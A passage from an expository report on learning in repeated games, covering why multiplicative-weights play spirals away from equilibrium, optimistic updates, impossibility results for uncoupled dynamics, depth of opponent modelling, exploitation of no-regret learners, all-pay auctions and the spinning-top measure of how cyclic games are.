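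Without an interior equilibrium, some actions die out first. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth action that lost to the other three, learners would gradually abandon it and then keep cycling among rock, paper and scissors. In two-player zero-sum games, current play can converge under these continuous rules only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure.

### Finite steps spiral outwards

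Real learners update in separate rounds, which is enough to break the closed loop. Suppose two players both start from A's mixture and use multiplicative weights with η = 1. In the first round, rock earns 0, paper +0.25 and scissors −0.25. The players multiply the probabilities by 1, 1.284 and 0.779, which gives 0.500, 0.321 and 0.195. Dividing these by their sum, 1.016, gives the new mixture. In the second round the payoffs are −0.124, +0.301 and −0.176, and the same procedure produces the next row.

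| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.0313 |
| After round 1 | 49.2% | 31.6% | 19.2% | 0.0298 |
| After round 2 | 42.5% | 41.8% | 15.7% | 0.0279 |
| After round 3 | 31.8% | 53.0% | 15.2% | 0.0256 |

By the third round, paper is already above the 50% maximum of the continuous loop, and scissors is below the 19.1% minimum.

The product falls because of the rescaling. The three payoffs add up to zero, so multiplying the probabilities by the exponential factors leaves their product unchanged. Dividing each probability by the total then divides the product by the cube of the total. The total is the average of e^(η*v*) across the mixture. Since the average payoff is zero and the exponential curve bends upwards, the total is greater than 1 unless all three actions earn the same, which happens only at the equilibrium.

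A smaller step slows the spiral but does not stop it. With η = 0.1, the first round reduces the product by 0.05% instead of 4.6%. But a lap takes about ten times as many rounds, so the drift per lap is roughly a tenth as large.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that play moves away from the equilibrium in all two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium. It approaches the boundary of the strategy space, where at least one action has a probability of zero. The result still holds if the step size shrinks slowly, so two learners' regret can vanish and their average play can converge while their current play gets ever further from equilibrium.

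Play still goes to the boundary when the feedback is random, as in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), where players update on the actions their opponents draw instead of on their opponents' full mixed strategies.

### Updates that anticipate

On a circular path, each ordinary step follows the direction that was right at its start, so it ends slightly outside the circle. A learner can correct for this by anticipating the next payoff. Optimistic multiplicative weights adds the most recent payoff to the running total a second time, as a guess at the next payoff, and replaces the guess with the real payoff once it arrives. In the formula, 2*v*ᵢ minus the previous round's *v*ᵢ takes the place of *v*ᵢ.

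This small change makes play spiral toward the equilibrium instead of away from it, provided the steps are small enough. In rock-paper-scissors with η = 0.3, a lap close to the equilibrium takes about 36 rounds under either rule. Ordinary multiplicative weights increases the distance from equilibrium by about 70% a lap, while the optimistic version reduces it by about 43%. If η is larger than 1, the optimistic rule also moves away from the equilibrium of this game.

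Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that current play converges under optimistic multiplicative weights in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. Orabona (2026) removed the uniqueness condition in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*. The proof covers any starting point with positive probabilities and any constant step size below 1/(3*L), where *L* measures how sharply payoffs respond to changes in strategy. In rock-paper-scissors *L* is 1, so any step size below one-third works. ChatGPT helped to find the key step, which rules out play getting stuck at a wrong point on the boundary. L. D. Popov had already proved in 1980 that a related optimistic rule, which follows payoff gradients, converges.

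Extra-gradient methods also converge in zero-sum games. Both players take a trial step, work out the payoffs they would face there, then go back and take the real step using those payoffs.

But convergence can be extremely slow. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, ran the optimistic rule for 1,500 rounds on two games with two actions per player. It approached equilibrium much more slowly when the equilibrium probabilities were 90% and 10% than when they were 50% each. They proved that the time needed can grow exponentially in 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium. An equilibrium near the boundary makes the learners spend many rounds where the correction that pulls play inwards almost vanishes.

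For any number of rounds fixed in advance, there is a two-action game in which current play is still far from equilibrium at the end. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) notes that the error of the averages, by contrast, shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. Lazarsfeld and co-authors also found that in two-action games the smallest duality gap in any round so far shrinks at a rate close to 1/√*t*. A designer who can stop training when the gap is small therefore gets a better guarantee than one who has to use the final strategies.

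### Changing payoffs and chaos

In the games discussed so far, the payoffs have been fixed. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) lets them vary in a repeating pattern, as they might with the time of day or the season, while the equilibrium stays the same. The continuous rules still produce recurrence, but the time averages may no longer approach the equilibrium.

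Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can happen. Suppose the rules alternate between the usual ones and their reverse, in which rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock. Equal mixing is the equilibrium under both sets of rules. Reversing the payoffs makes the replicator equation run backwards, so the players retrace their path. If they start from A's mixture and the rules reverse after every third of a lap, they go back and forth along the same third of the loop. The share of scissors never rises above 25%, so its average can't reach one-third. Fiez and co-authors proved that in two-player games the average payoffs still converge to their equilibrium values.

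Learning can also be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow until long-range prediction becomes impossible. In 2002, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer found chaos in a zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors in which draws also carry a payoff. Chaotic play can still be recurrent, returning close to its starting point again and again by unpredictable routes. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites this result among several examples of chaos in small games, along with numerical work suggesting that chaos is typical.

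Chaos can also arise without a conflict of interests. In a congestion game, players choose between options, such as two roads, that get slower as more people use them. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) cites a proof by Chotibut and colleagues that multiplicative weights can behave chaotically in such games even with only two options. The averages of fictitious play converge in these games because they are potential games, so a smoother rule like multiplicative weights doesn't always produce calmer behaviour.

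### Learning without knowing the opponent's payoffs

Optimistic updates fix the problem in zero-sum games. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) partly answered whether some cleverer rule would work in every game. They call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments depend on the player's own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. This restriction is natural because players can see what their opponents do more easily than why they do it. The replicator equation is uncoupled.

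Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule of a certain kind is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, even among games with only one equilibrium. One version of the proof uses Jordan's three-player coin game, in which each player shows heads half the time at equilibrium.

1. Change player 3's prizes slightly. Player 3 wants to differ from player 1, so player 1 must now show heads with probability, say, 0.51 to keep player 3 indifferent. The other two stay at 0.5.
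2. A rule that reaches equilibrium in this altered game must leave player 1 at rest at 0.51 when the others are at 0.5.
3. Player 1 doesn't know player 3's prizes, so player 1 must also stay at rest at that point in the original game, where it is not an equilibrium.
4. The same holds for every probability near 0.5 and for all three players. A player who drifts away from 0.5 alone therefore feels no pull back.

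Small deviations die out only if every eigenvalue of the matrix describing how the players respond to them has a negative real part. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, which describe how each player responds to their own deviations. These entries are all zero, so the eigenvalues cannot all have negative real parts.

The theorem applies to deterministic rules in continuous time that respond smoothly to the current strategies and have no other memory. It also requires small deviations from equilibrium to shrink exponentially. It rules out guaranteed convergence across all games in a small neighbourhood of Jordan's game, but it does not rule out convergence in special classes such as zero-sum games, where a player who knows their own payoffs also knows the opponent's.

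Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists. For example, each player can repeat an action if nobody changed in the last two rounds and the action was a best response, and otherwise choose at random. Play settles only at a pure equilibrium, and the random choices eventually reach one. This is closer to a blind search than to learning, and in a large game it could take an enormous number of rounds.

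Deterministic learners can also benefit from memory. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, studied rules with extra internal variables, which can store forecasts or summaries of past payoffs. They proved that for any finite game with an isolated equilibrium in which every player uses every action, some uncoupled rule of this kind leads to the equilibrium from nearby starting points. But no single rule works for every such game, because they constructed pairs of games for which any rule that works near the equilibrium of one fails near that of the other. Some equilibria also require internal variables that are unstable by themselves, which is hard to reconcile with a learner that reliably finds the best response when payoffs stop changing.

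Memory matters even more when strategies are quantum states. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) describes four games in which one player has a fixed best strategy and the other must respond with its mirror image. Two rounds of best-responding solve the classical version. In the quantum version, no physical device can turn an unknown state into its mirror image, so no memoryless rule converges in all four games. Two bits of memory are enough, because the player can guess which of the four states the opponent is using, test the guess and change it when the test fails. If the opponent's state can be any pure state of a quantum bit, no finite memory is enough.

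### When even knowing all the payoffs is not enough

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem assumes that players don't know one another's payoffs. Milionis and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their theorem covers every continuous, deterministic and memoryless rule, including rules designed with full knowledge of the game, but its standard for success is stricter.

The proof uses a game with three actions per player whose equilibria form a closed ring. The space of all possible strategies has no hole but the ring does, so no continuous motion can pull the whole space onto the ring, just as a drumhead can't shrink onto its rim without tearing. Under any continuous learning rule, play from some starting points must therefore stay away from the equilibria.

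A point is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return with the help of arbitrarily small nudges along the way. Milionis and co-authors proved that the chain recurrent points cannot be exactly the equilibria under any rule for this game. The result also holds for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than about 0.09 by switching strategies when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The approximate version holds for a range of similar games too, so it does not depend on this game's exact payoffs.

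The coincidence is essential for exact equilibria. Almost all games are nondegenerate, which implies that they have finitely many equilibria. In any such game, a trivial rule meets the standard by computing one equilibrium in advance and heading straight for it. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that this rule works even in the ring game if play from every start only has to end at some equilibrium. The 2022 theorem rules out only a stronger form of convergence, which treats all the equilibria on the ring alike.

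The trivial rule is useless as a model of learning because players must know an equilibrium before they start. Finding an equilibrium is a complete problem for a class called PPAD, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Biggar and colleagues therefore conjecture that if players could quickly compute each step of a rule that reaches equilibrium in every game, every problem in PPAD would have a fast solution. The rule may take an exponential number of steps, so the difficulty of finding equilibria does not immediately prove the conjecture.

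They proved similar results for two families of convergent rules, and for any rule that comes with an easily computed measure of progress towards equilibrium. The general conjecture remains open, and one common method of proof is unlikely to settle it. That method would treat the rule as a black box, observe where it moves from a manageable number of points, and use those observations to find an equilibrium. Biggar and co-authors showed that, if PPAD problems are hard, then for some convergent rules these observations reveal nothing that couldn't already have been computed without them.

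## Modelling an opponent who is modelling you

The learning rules described so far respond to an opponent's past or current play. A player can also try to predict the opponent's next move by reasoning about what the opponent expects, what the opponent thinks the player expects, and so on. The number of nested steps is the player's modelling depth.

### Levels of reasoning

Economists often describe such reasoning with the level-*k* model. A level-0 player follows a simple habit, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. If the habit in rock-paper-scissors is to play rock, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors, and level 3 plays rock again, so the actions repeat every three levels.

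The result therefore depends only on the difference in depth, modulo three:

- If the players are 0, 3 or 6 levels apart, they draw.
- If they are 1, 4 or 7 levels apart, the deeper player wins.
- If they are 2, 5 or 8 levels apart, the deeper player loses.

A level-2 player loses to a level-0 player because it plays scissors to beat a level-1 player's paper, but level 0 plays rock. A level-4 player beats a level-0 player only by luck, because it chose paper to beat level 3's rock. The cross-play table of five rock-paper-scissors generations near the start of the report also gives the results for levels 0 to 4.

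Reasoning more steps ahead is therefore of little use to a player who can't tell how many steps the opponent is taking, as Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) argue in *Game Theory of Mind*. Suppose a player thinks the opponent is level 1 and will play paper with probability *q*, and is otherwise level 0 and will play rock. Scissors earns an average of 2*q* − 1 and paper earns 1 − *q*, so scissors is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. A player who is less sure than that should reason one step instead of two. Iocaine Powder, a program written for rock-paper-scissors tournaments, tracks which level of reasoning has been winning.

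### Estimating depth during play

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, built an agent that does something similar in more complicated games. Before the contest, the agent practises against many opponents. From these games it learns an environment model, which predicts what will happen after any pair of actions, and a level-0 opponent model, which predicts the opponent's next action from past behaviour. During the contest, the agent repeats the following steps:

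1. It adjusts the level-0 model to fit the opponent's latest actions.
2. It simulates the next few moves, acting as it would if the level-0 model were right, and looks for the opponent's most profitable reply.
3. It trains a copy of the level-0 model on these replies. This copy is the level-1 model, which predicts an opponent who has anticipated the agent's response.
4. It builds a level-2 model from the level-1 model in the same way, and can continue to higher levels.
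5. It combines the predictions of all the levels, giving more weight to those that have fitted the opponent's real actions, and responds to the combination.

The agent computes the weights with Bayes' rule. Suppose three levels start with equal weights, and the opponent takes an action that had a probability of 20% under the first level, 60% under the second and 10% under the third. Dividing each probability by the sum of all three gives new weights of 22%, 67% and 11%. The agent averages such weights over recent moves, counting the latest most, so it can track an opponent whose depth of reasoning changes.

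Yu and colleagues tested the agent in two zero-sum games. In one, the players move around a field with three landmarks, and their scores depend on which landmarks they touch. In the other, the agent is a football goalkeeper facing a single shooter. The table compares the agent with Meta-MAPG, a method that trains an agent to account for its opponents' future learning, and PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no opponent model.

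| | Fixed opponent | Opponent that learns from rewards | Opponent that predicts the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark score, new agent | −1.19 | −1.66 | −2.75 |
| Landmark score, Meta-MAPG | −2.01 | −5.76 | −6.14 |
| Landmark score, PPO | −13.29 | −18.42 | −20.51 |
| Goalkeeper wins, new agent | 59.5% | 51.3% | 64.2% |
| Goalkeeper wins, Meta-MAPG | 44.4% | 36.6% | 31.1% |
| Goalkeeper wins, PPO | 40.6% | 21.5% | 25.8% |

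When Yu and colleagues removed the higher levels, the agent did about as well against fixed opponents but worse against the other two kinds. So the recursion helps against opponents who adapt. But the weights did not always settle on the correct level, even against a fixed opponent, where level 0 should get the most weight. The level-0 model sometimes had too little data to be accurate, and its errors carried over into the levels built on it. A mixture can evidently predict well without identifying the opponent's depth.

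No opponent in these two games used the same algorithm as the agent it played, so the results don't show what happens when two such agents try to out-anticipate each other.

### Can two good predictors predict each other?

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer modelled players who start with beliefs about the opponent's plan for the whole repeated game, update them by Bayes' rule and always play a best response. They showed that if each player's beliefs give some probability, however small, to the opponent's actual plan, each will learn to predict the other and play will approach that of a Nash equilibrium.

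Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed how hard it is to meet this condition. No beliefs can prepare a player for every plan. Whatever forecasting rule the player uses, one possible opponent works out the forecast each round and does whatever it rates as less likely. Players must therefore concentrate on some smaller set of plans, and Nachbar asked whether a reasonable set could have two properties:

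- If both players choose plans from the set, each learns to predict the other.
- Each player has a best response that is also in the set.

A set of plans is "reasonable" here if it is neutral, which means it must treat both players alike and ignore their payoffs. If it contains a plan, it must also contain trivial variants, such as the same plan with heads and tails swapped. If it contains a randomised plan, it must also contain a deterministic version. For example, the set of all plans that a player could write as a finite computer program is neutral.

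In matching pennies, no neutral set has both properties. Neutrality implies that for any deterministic plan in A's set, B's set contains a plan that beats it in every round. If A could learn to predict B's plan, A would foresee the losses and do better by playing differently, so A's original plan can't be a best response. Randomised plans fail as well, because if one were optimal, its deterministic versions would be too. Each player's best response therefore lies outside the set of plans that the opponent is prepared for.

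Nachbar's 1996 working paper illustrates this with three plans: always heads, always tails, and tossing a fair coin. Player A wins when the coins match, and B wins when they differ. An obvious best response for A is to copy B's first move forever, and for B it is to play the opposite of A's first move forever. Neither response is among the three plans. If both players open with heads, A continues with heads, B switches to tails, and B wins every round from then on. A has seen B play heads and then tails, which rules out both constant plans, so A concludes that B is tossing a fair coin. Every action is equally good against a fair coin, so A has no reason to stop playing heads.

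The theorem covers matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors however much the players care about the future. It also covers any other repeated two-player game in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that never does worse than any other), if the players are impatient enough. The theorem shows only that prediction may fail. Norman (2022) points out in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to learn only the optimal plans, not every plan in the set. With this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in some of Nachbar's games, including coordination games.

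Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, obtained a stronger result by assuming that players don't know each other's payoffs. They start with a zero-sum game whose equilibria use every action, such as matching pennies, and add a small random amount to each payoff before play begins. Players know their own payoffs and the distribution of the random amounts, always play exact best responses, and learn only from observed actions. They may hold any beliefs and use any forecasting method. For almost every draw of the payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium.

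The argument is simplest when players care only about the current round:

1. Suppose both players forecast accurately and both are certain to play a particular side. One of them must be losing, and that player would have foreseen it and switched. So at least one player must be randomising.
2. An exact optimiser randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. That requires the forecast probability of heads to equal one particular number, which depends on the player's payoffs.
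3. After ten rounds there are only finitely many possible histories, and so finitely many possible forecasts. A payoff drawn from a continuous range has zero chance of making one of them exactly right.

Most of the proof deals with patient players, who might use more elaborate plans. The argument depends on exact optimisation, so it does not apply to a player who randomises whenever two actions are nearly equally good. The failure is also limited to the players' own predictions. Foster and Young note that an outside observer may still see the averages converge to equilibrium, as they do under fictitious play in matching pennies.

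### Profiting from a no-regret learner

Predicting an opponent is much easier when the opponent isn't also predicting you. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) study a player, the optimiser, who knows that the opponent uses a no-regret rule. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimiser could earn by publicly committing to a mixed strategy if the opponent then best-responds. The optimiser can earn very nearly this value against any no-regret learner by playing the same mixed strategy every round, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant.

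In some games the optimiser can earn much more, as in this example from Deng and colleagues, with a particular number filled in. The optimiser chooses the row, and each cell lists the optimiser's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimiser wants the learner to choose Right while the optimiser plays Bottom, but a learner who expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Middle.

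Suppose the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner who nearly always chooses the action with the highest running total. After the first half, the totals are +50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. During the second half, Left loses a point a round and falls below Right after 50 rounds. Middle gains a point a round but catches up with Right only at the end. The learner therefore plays Right for about 450 rounds, and the optimiser earns 900 points, an average of 0.9 a round.

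The learner earned 50 points from Left in the first half, lost them in the next 50 rounds and earned nothing after that. It has no regret, because the best single action would also have earned 0. Multiplicative weights behaves in nearly the same way over a long enough contest, because it too depends on running totals. In a market, a seller who knows that a buyer learns this way can eventually extract the buyer's entire gain from trade, according to a 2018 result by Mark Braverman and colleagues that Hartline (2026) reviews in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*.

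Requiring the learner to have low swap regret prevents this. Swap regret measures how much more the learner would have earned if, in all the rounds when it chose a given action, it had played the best alternative instead. In the example, Middle would have earned 450 points in the 450 rounds when the learner played Right, so swap regret is 0.45 a round over the whole contest. A learner whose swap regret shrinks to zero would have moved to Middle. Deng and colleagues proved that, against such a learner, the optimiser can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any learner without low swap regret there is a game in which an optimiser can beat the Stackelberg value.

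Ordinary no-regret learning is enough to protect the learner when it has only two actions or when the game is zero-sum. In a zero-sum game the Stackelberg value equals the equilibrium value *v*, so the optimiser gains nothing extra by knowing the learner's rule. Fictitious play does not give the learner this protection.

The protection can take a long time to take effect. Hartline gives a game in which the learner prefers one action to another by a small amount ε, while the other action is worth one point to the optimiser. If ε is 0.001, a learner with 0.0005 of regret per round can still be giving the optimiser half a point per round. In games with private information or several stages, protection also requires stronger conditions than low swap regret.

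An optimiser may also have to discover the best commitment by trial and error. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game where the number of rounds this takes grows polynomially with the number of actions if the learner has low swap regret, but exponentially if the learner follows running totals. Low swap regret makes a learner harder to manipulate, but in this game it also helps the optimiser find the best commitment sooner. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a counterexample showing that the optimiser may not even get the Stackelberg value against two or more learners. If both players try to lead, neither is the predictable follower that these results require, and trained agents sometimes end up trying to extort each other.

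### Feigned weakness

In Deng and colleagues' game, the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds, which builds a false record that it later exploits. A conservative poker player who suddenly turns aggressive does the same. Ganzfried and Sun point out that the conservative opening need not be deliberate. A player who is dealt bad cards will look conservative, and may then notice this image and exploit it.

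Errors in an opponent model usually do little harm when the opponent isn't trying to deceive. Ganzfried and Sun show that if every estimated probability is close to the true one, the expected payoff is also close to the predicted payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, if each probability is off by at most 0.01, the two payoffs differ by at most 0.03 a round. A deceptive opponent makes the errors large by changing strategy completely once the model has formed.

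But an agent loses points while it sets up a deception. Suppose A plays rock for 100 rounds against an opponent who best-responds to A's past frequencies. The opponent plays paper and wins about 100 points. A then switches to scissors, and the opponent keeps playing paper for another 50 rounds, until A has played scissors more than half as often as rock. A wins back only 50 points. If each round is worth ten times as much after the switch, A wins 500 points, more than it lost.

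In a fixed zero-sum game, the limit on an optimiser's earnings from a no-regret learner includes the rounds it loses while pretending to be weak, so feigning weakness against such a learner can't be profitable in the long run. The tactic can work only if the player loses little while creating the false record, the stakes rise, or the opponent's model is slow to change.

Some newer exploiters adapt quickly but have had little training against deceptive opponents. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games*, trained a single neural network to adjust to unfamiliar opponents from the record of play, without further training. They generated the training opponents at random or took them from successive stages of equilibrium-finding algorithms. Each opponent keeps to one strategy, so none sets a trap and then changes strategy.

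### How deep does it pay to go?

Simulations suggest that the first few levels of modelling bring most of the benefit. Competition might therefore not push modelling depth up without limit, as it could if a deeper player always beat a shallower one.

Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated agents that model their opponents to different depths in four competitive games, including rock-paper-scissors. Depth-0 agents model only the opponent's behaviour, while depth-1 agents also consider what the opponent believes about them. Agents of depth 1 and depth 2 clearly outperformed shallower opponents, but moving to depth 3 helped much less. Yu and colleagues likewise found little difference between using two, three and four levels of opponent model, although each level requires more computation.

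Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, asked which depths would survive natural selection. They simulated agents of depths 0 to 4. A depth-0 agent tracks how often the opponent chooses each action, and a deeper agent assumes that the opponent is shallower and tries to work out by how much. Every pairing played 500 simulations each of hide-and-seek, which is zero-sum, and battle of the sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Devaine and colleagues then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation.

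In hide-and-seek, the deeper agent always won on average. This differs from the level-*k* rotation, where level 2 loses to level 0, because these agents estimate the opponent's depth instead of assuming it is one less than their own. The advantage shrank as the gap in depth grew, since a very deep agent has more possibilities to tell apart. Even so, depth 0 died out first, then depths 1, 2 and 3, leaving only depth 4. The populations never cycled. Depth 4 was the deepest type available, so the results don't show whether evolution would have stopped there.

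Coordination favoured shallower agents, and evolution produced a mixture of depths 1 and 2. Two agents of depth 0, or two of depth 1, coordinated badly, while pairs of different depths did well. Depths beyond 2 brought no further benefit. These limits arose even though deeper reasoning carried no penalty.

Erik Mohlin's *Evolution of Theories of Mind* (2012) concludes instead that when fixed level-*k* types compete, shallow types survive alongside deeper ones under plausible conditions. Mohlin extends the model to players who start their reasoning from the average of past play and to players who can partly observe each other's type. Rock-paper-scissors shows why deeper reasoning need not win in such models. Levels 0, 1 and 2 play rock, paper and scissors respectively, so under the replicator equation their shares cycle around the closed loop described earlier. Level 3 plays rock, so it earns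 the same as level 0. An earlier model by Dale Stahl led to the conclusion that being right is as good as being smart, as Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues recount in *Evolution of a theory of mind* (2024).

Lenaerts and colleagues modelled players who sometimes make mistakes in reasoning about each other. Two players take turns to claim 80% of a pot or let it double. Each player wants to claim the pot one step before they expect the other to, so each level of reasoning moves the claim one step earlier. Without mistakes, a player of depth 2 who starts by expecting a claim at step 3 claims the pot at step 1. The researchers let 25 combinations of depth and starting belief compete in a population of 500, and fitted the model to experiments with people. In the best fit, the error rate was about 19% per reasoning step, and most players reasoned to a limited depth and the population claimed the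 pot about halfway through. Higher error rates favoured shallower reasoning.

Prediction also helps an agent less when its competitors predict. In *Collective motion of predictive swarms*, simulated agents compete for a resource. A few agents that look ahead do better than a crowd that doesn't, but they get less of the resource when many competitors also look ahead.

Modelling an opponent takes computing time that could otherwise go into planning. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, tested two planning algorithms in a simple war game. Adding any opponent model roughly doubled the time per decision. With little computing time and an unknown opponent, one algorithm did better with no explicit model, while the other did better when it included the opponent's moves in its own search.

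### An auction in which both players pay

These limits come from reasoning itself, but another comes from the value of winning. The all-pay auction is a simple model of this limit. Two players bid for a prize worth *V*. The higher bidder gets the prize, but both pay their bids.

Suppose *V* is 100 and bids go up in steps of 10. The players take turns choosing the best response to each other's current bid, and the auction runs again after each change. A player who can't make a profit bids nothing.

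| Change | A's bid | B's bid | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 5 | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| 6 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| 7 | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| 8 | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| 9 | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 11 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Outbidding A's 90 would cost B the full value of the prize, so B drops to zero. A then needs to bid only 10, and the contest starts again. The bids follow a cycle, but an observer who saw only the first nine changes could not distinguish it from escalation without knowing *V*, because each new bid beats every earlier one and spending keeps rising.

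The auction has no equilibrium in which both players choose fixed bids, since at least one could always gain by changing. If players can bid any amount, in equilibrium each chooses a bid at random, with every amount from 0 to *V* equally likely. A bid of *b* then wins with probability *b*/*V*, so its expected winnings are *V* × *b*/*V* = *b*. This equals its cost, so every bid in the range earns zero on average. Each player spends *V*/2 on average, and together they spend *V*, the entire value of the prize. Total spending over the best-response cycle is similar, averaging 90 in the table and approaching 100 as the steps get smaller.

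Suppose the bids are what two players spend on predicting each other, and the better predictor wins the prize. Spending would then rise until it nearly used up the prize, collapse and rise again. No experiment described here has measured this pattern in spending on prediction. The auction assumes that slightly higher spending always wins and that players can cut their spending at any time. But modelling an opponent more deeply often brings little advantage, and a prediction method stays useful after a player has developed it. Trading firms' race for speed fits the auction better, because a tiny lead can win a whole trade.

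Spending also falls if the players are unequal. Suppose prediction of any given quality costs B twice as much as it costs A, and the prize is still 100. In equilibrium, B spends nothing half the time, and A never spends more than 50. Each spends 25 on average, for a total of 50, and A makes an average profit of 50.

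## How cyclic real games are

Whether agents cycle through exploiting one another depends on the game as well as on how they learn. In rock-paper-scissors, any player who does not choose the three moves with equal probability can be beaten by some opponent. In chess, a grandmaster beats a beginner whatever either expects the other to do, and most players can be ranked from weakest to strongest.

Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents the strength of a strategy, and width represents how much cycling there is among strategies of about that strength. The top is widest at middling skill and narrows towards both ends.

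Czarnecki and co-authors start from what keeps people playing a game. Practice has to improve results, so strong players must usually beat weak ones. There must also be different styles, so that players of similar strength have good and bad match-ups. They expect style to matter less as players get stronger. The bottom of the skill range is narrow because few strategies lose to everything, even among those that try to.

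### Sorting strategies into clusters

To measure the width, they introduced Nash clustering, which treats each complete way of playing as a single action in a large table:

1. Record the average result of every strategy against every other.
2. Find the Nash equilibrium of this table. The strategies that it plays with positive probability form the top cluster.
3. Remove them, find the equilibrium of the remaining table, and take its strategies as the next cluster.
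4. Repeat until no strategies are left.

If there are several equilibria, the procedure uses the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly. Here is an invented example with five strategies, showing the row strategy's average payoff:

| | V | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| W | −0.2 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.5 |
| X | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
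| Y | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Z | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0 |

V beats everything, so the equilibrium is to play V all the time, and V is the top cluster. Without V, the equilibrium is to play W, X and Y a third of the time each. Each of these three earns zero against that mixture, while Z loses an average of 0.3, so W, X and Y form the middle cluster and Z is the bottom one. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, which is the spinning-top shape on a very small scale.

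A higher cluster never loses to a lower one if both sides mix their strategies optimally. An individual strategy from a lower cluster can still beat one from a higher cluster, as when Z beats Y.

Researchers can also measure cyclicity by the length of the longest cycle, but finding that cycle in a large table is computationally hard, so they often count cycles of three instead. This table has two such cycles. In the first, W beats X, X beats Y and Y beats W. In the second, Y beats W, W beats Z and Z beats Y. The second cycle spans two clusters, so cluster size and the number of cycles of three need not agree.

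*The Network HHD*, by Strang, Abbott and Thomas, uses a method that splits each result into a ranked part and a cyclic part. In a complete table, a strategy's rating is its average payoff, with its payoff against itself counted as zero. The ranked part of a result is the difference between the two strategies' ratings, and the rest is cyclic. W and X both have a rating of 0.06, so W's entire win over X is cyclic. Measured by the sum of squares over all ten pairings, the table is 56% cyclic and 44% ranked.

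### Cycles hidden in coded moves

Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that many games contain extremely long cycles. They call a game *n*-bit communicative if each player can send the other *n* bits of information through their moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Rock-paper-scissors allows zero bits, because the first move ends the game.

The theorem starts with any table of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ strategies, rounded down to a whole number. The only requirement is that the table is consistent, so that if one strategy beats another, the other loses. An *n*-bit communicative game always contains a set of strategies that produces exactly this table. The construction works as follows:

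1. Give each strategy a number.
2. Each strategy uses its early moves to spell out its number in code.
3. Both sides now know both numbers, and they look up the result in the table.
4. They play the rest of the game so that this result happens.

To get a cycle, choose a table in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last.

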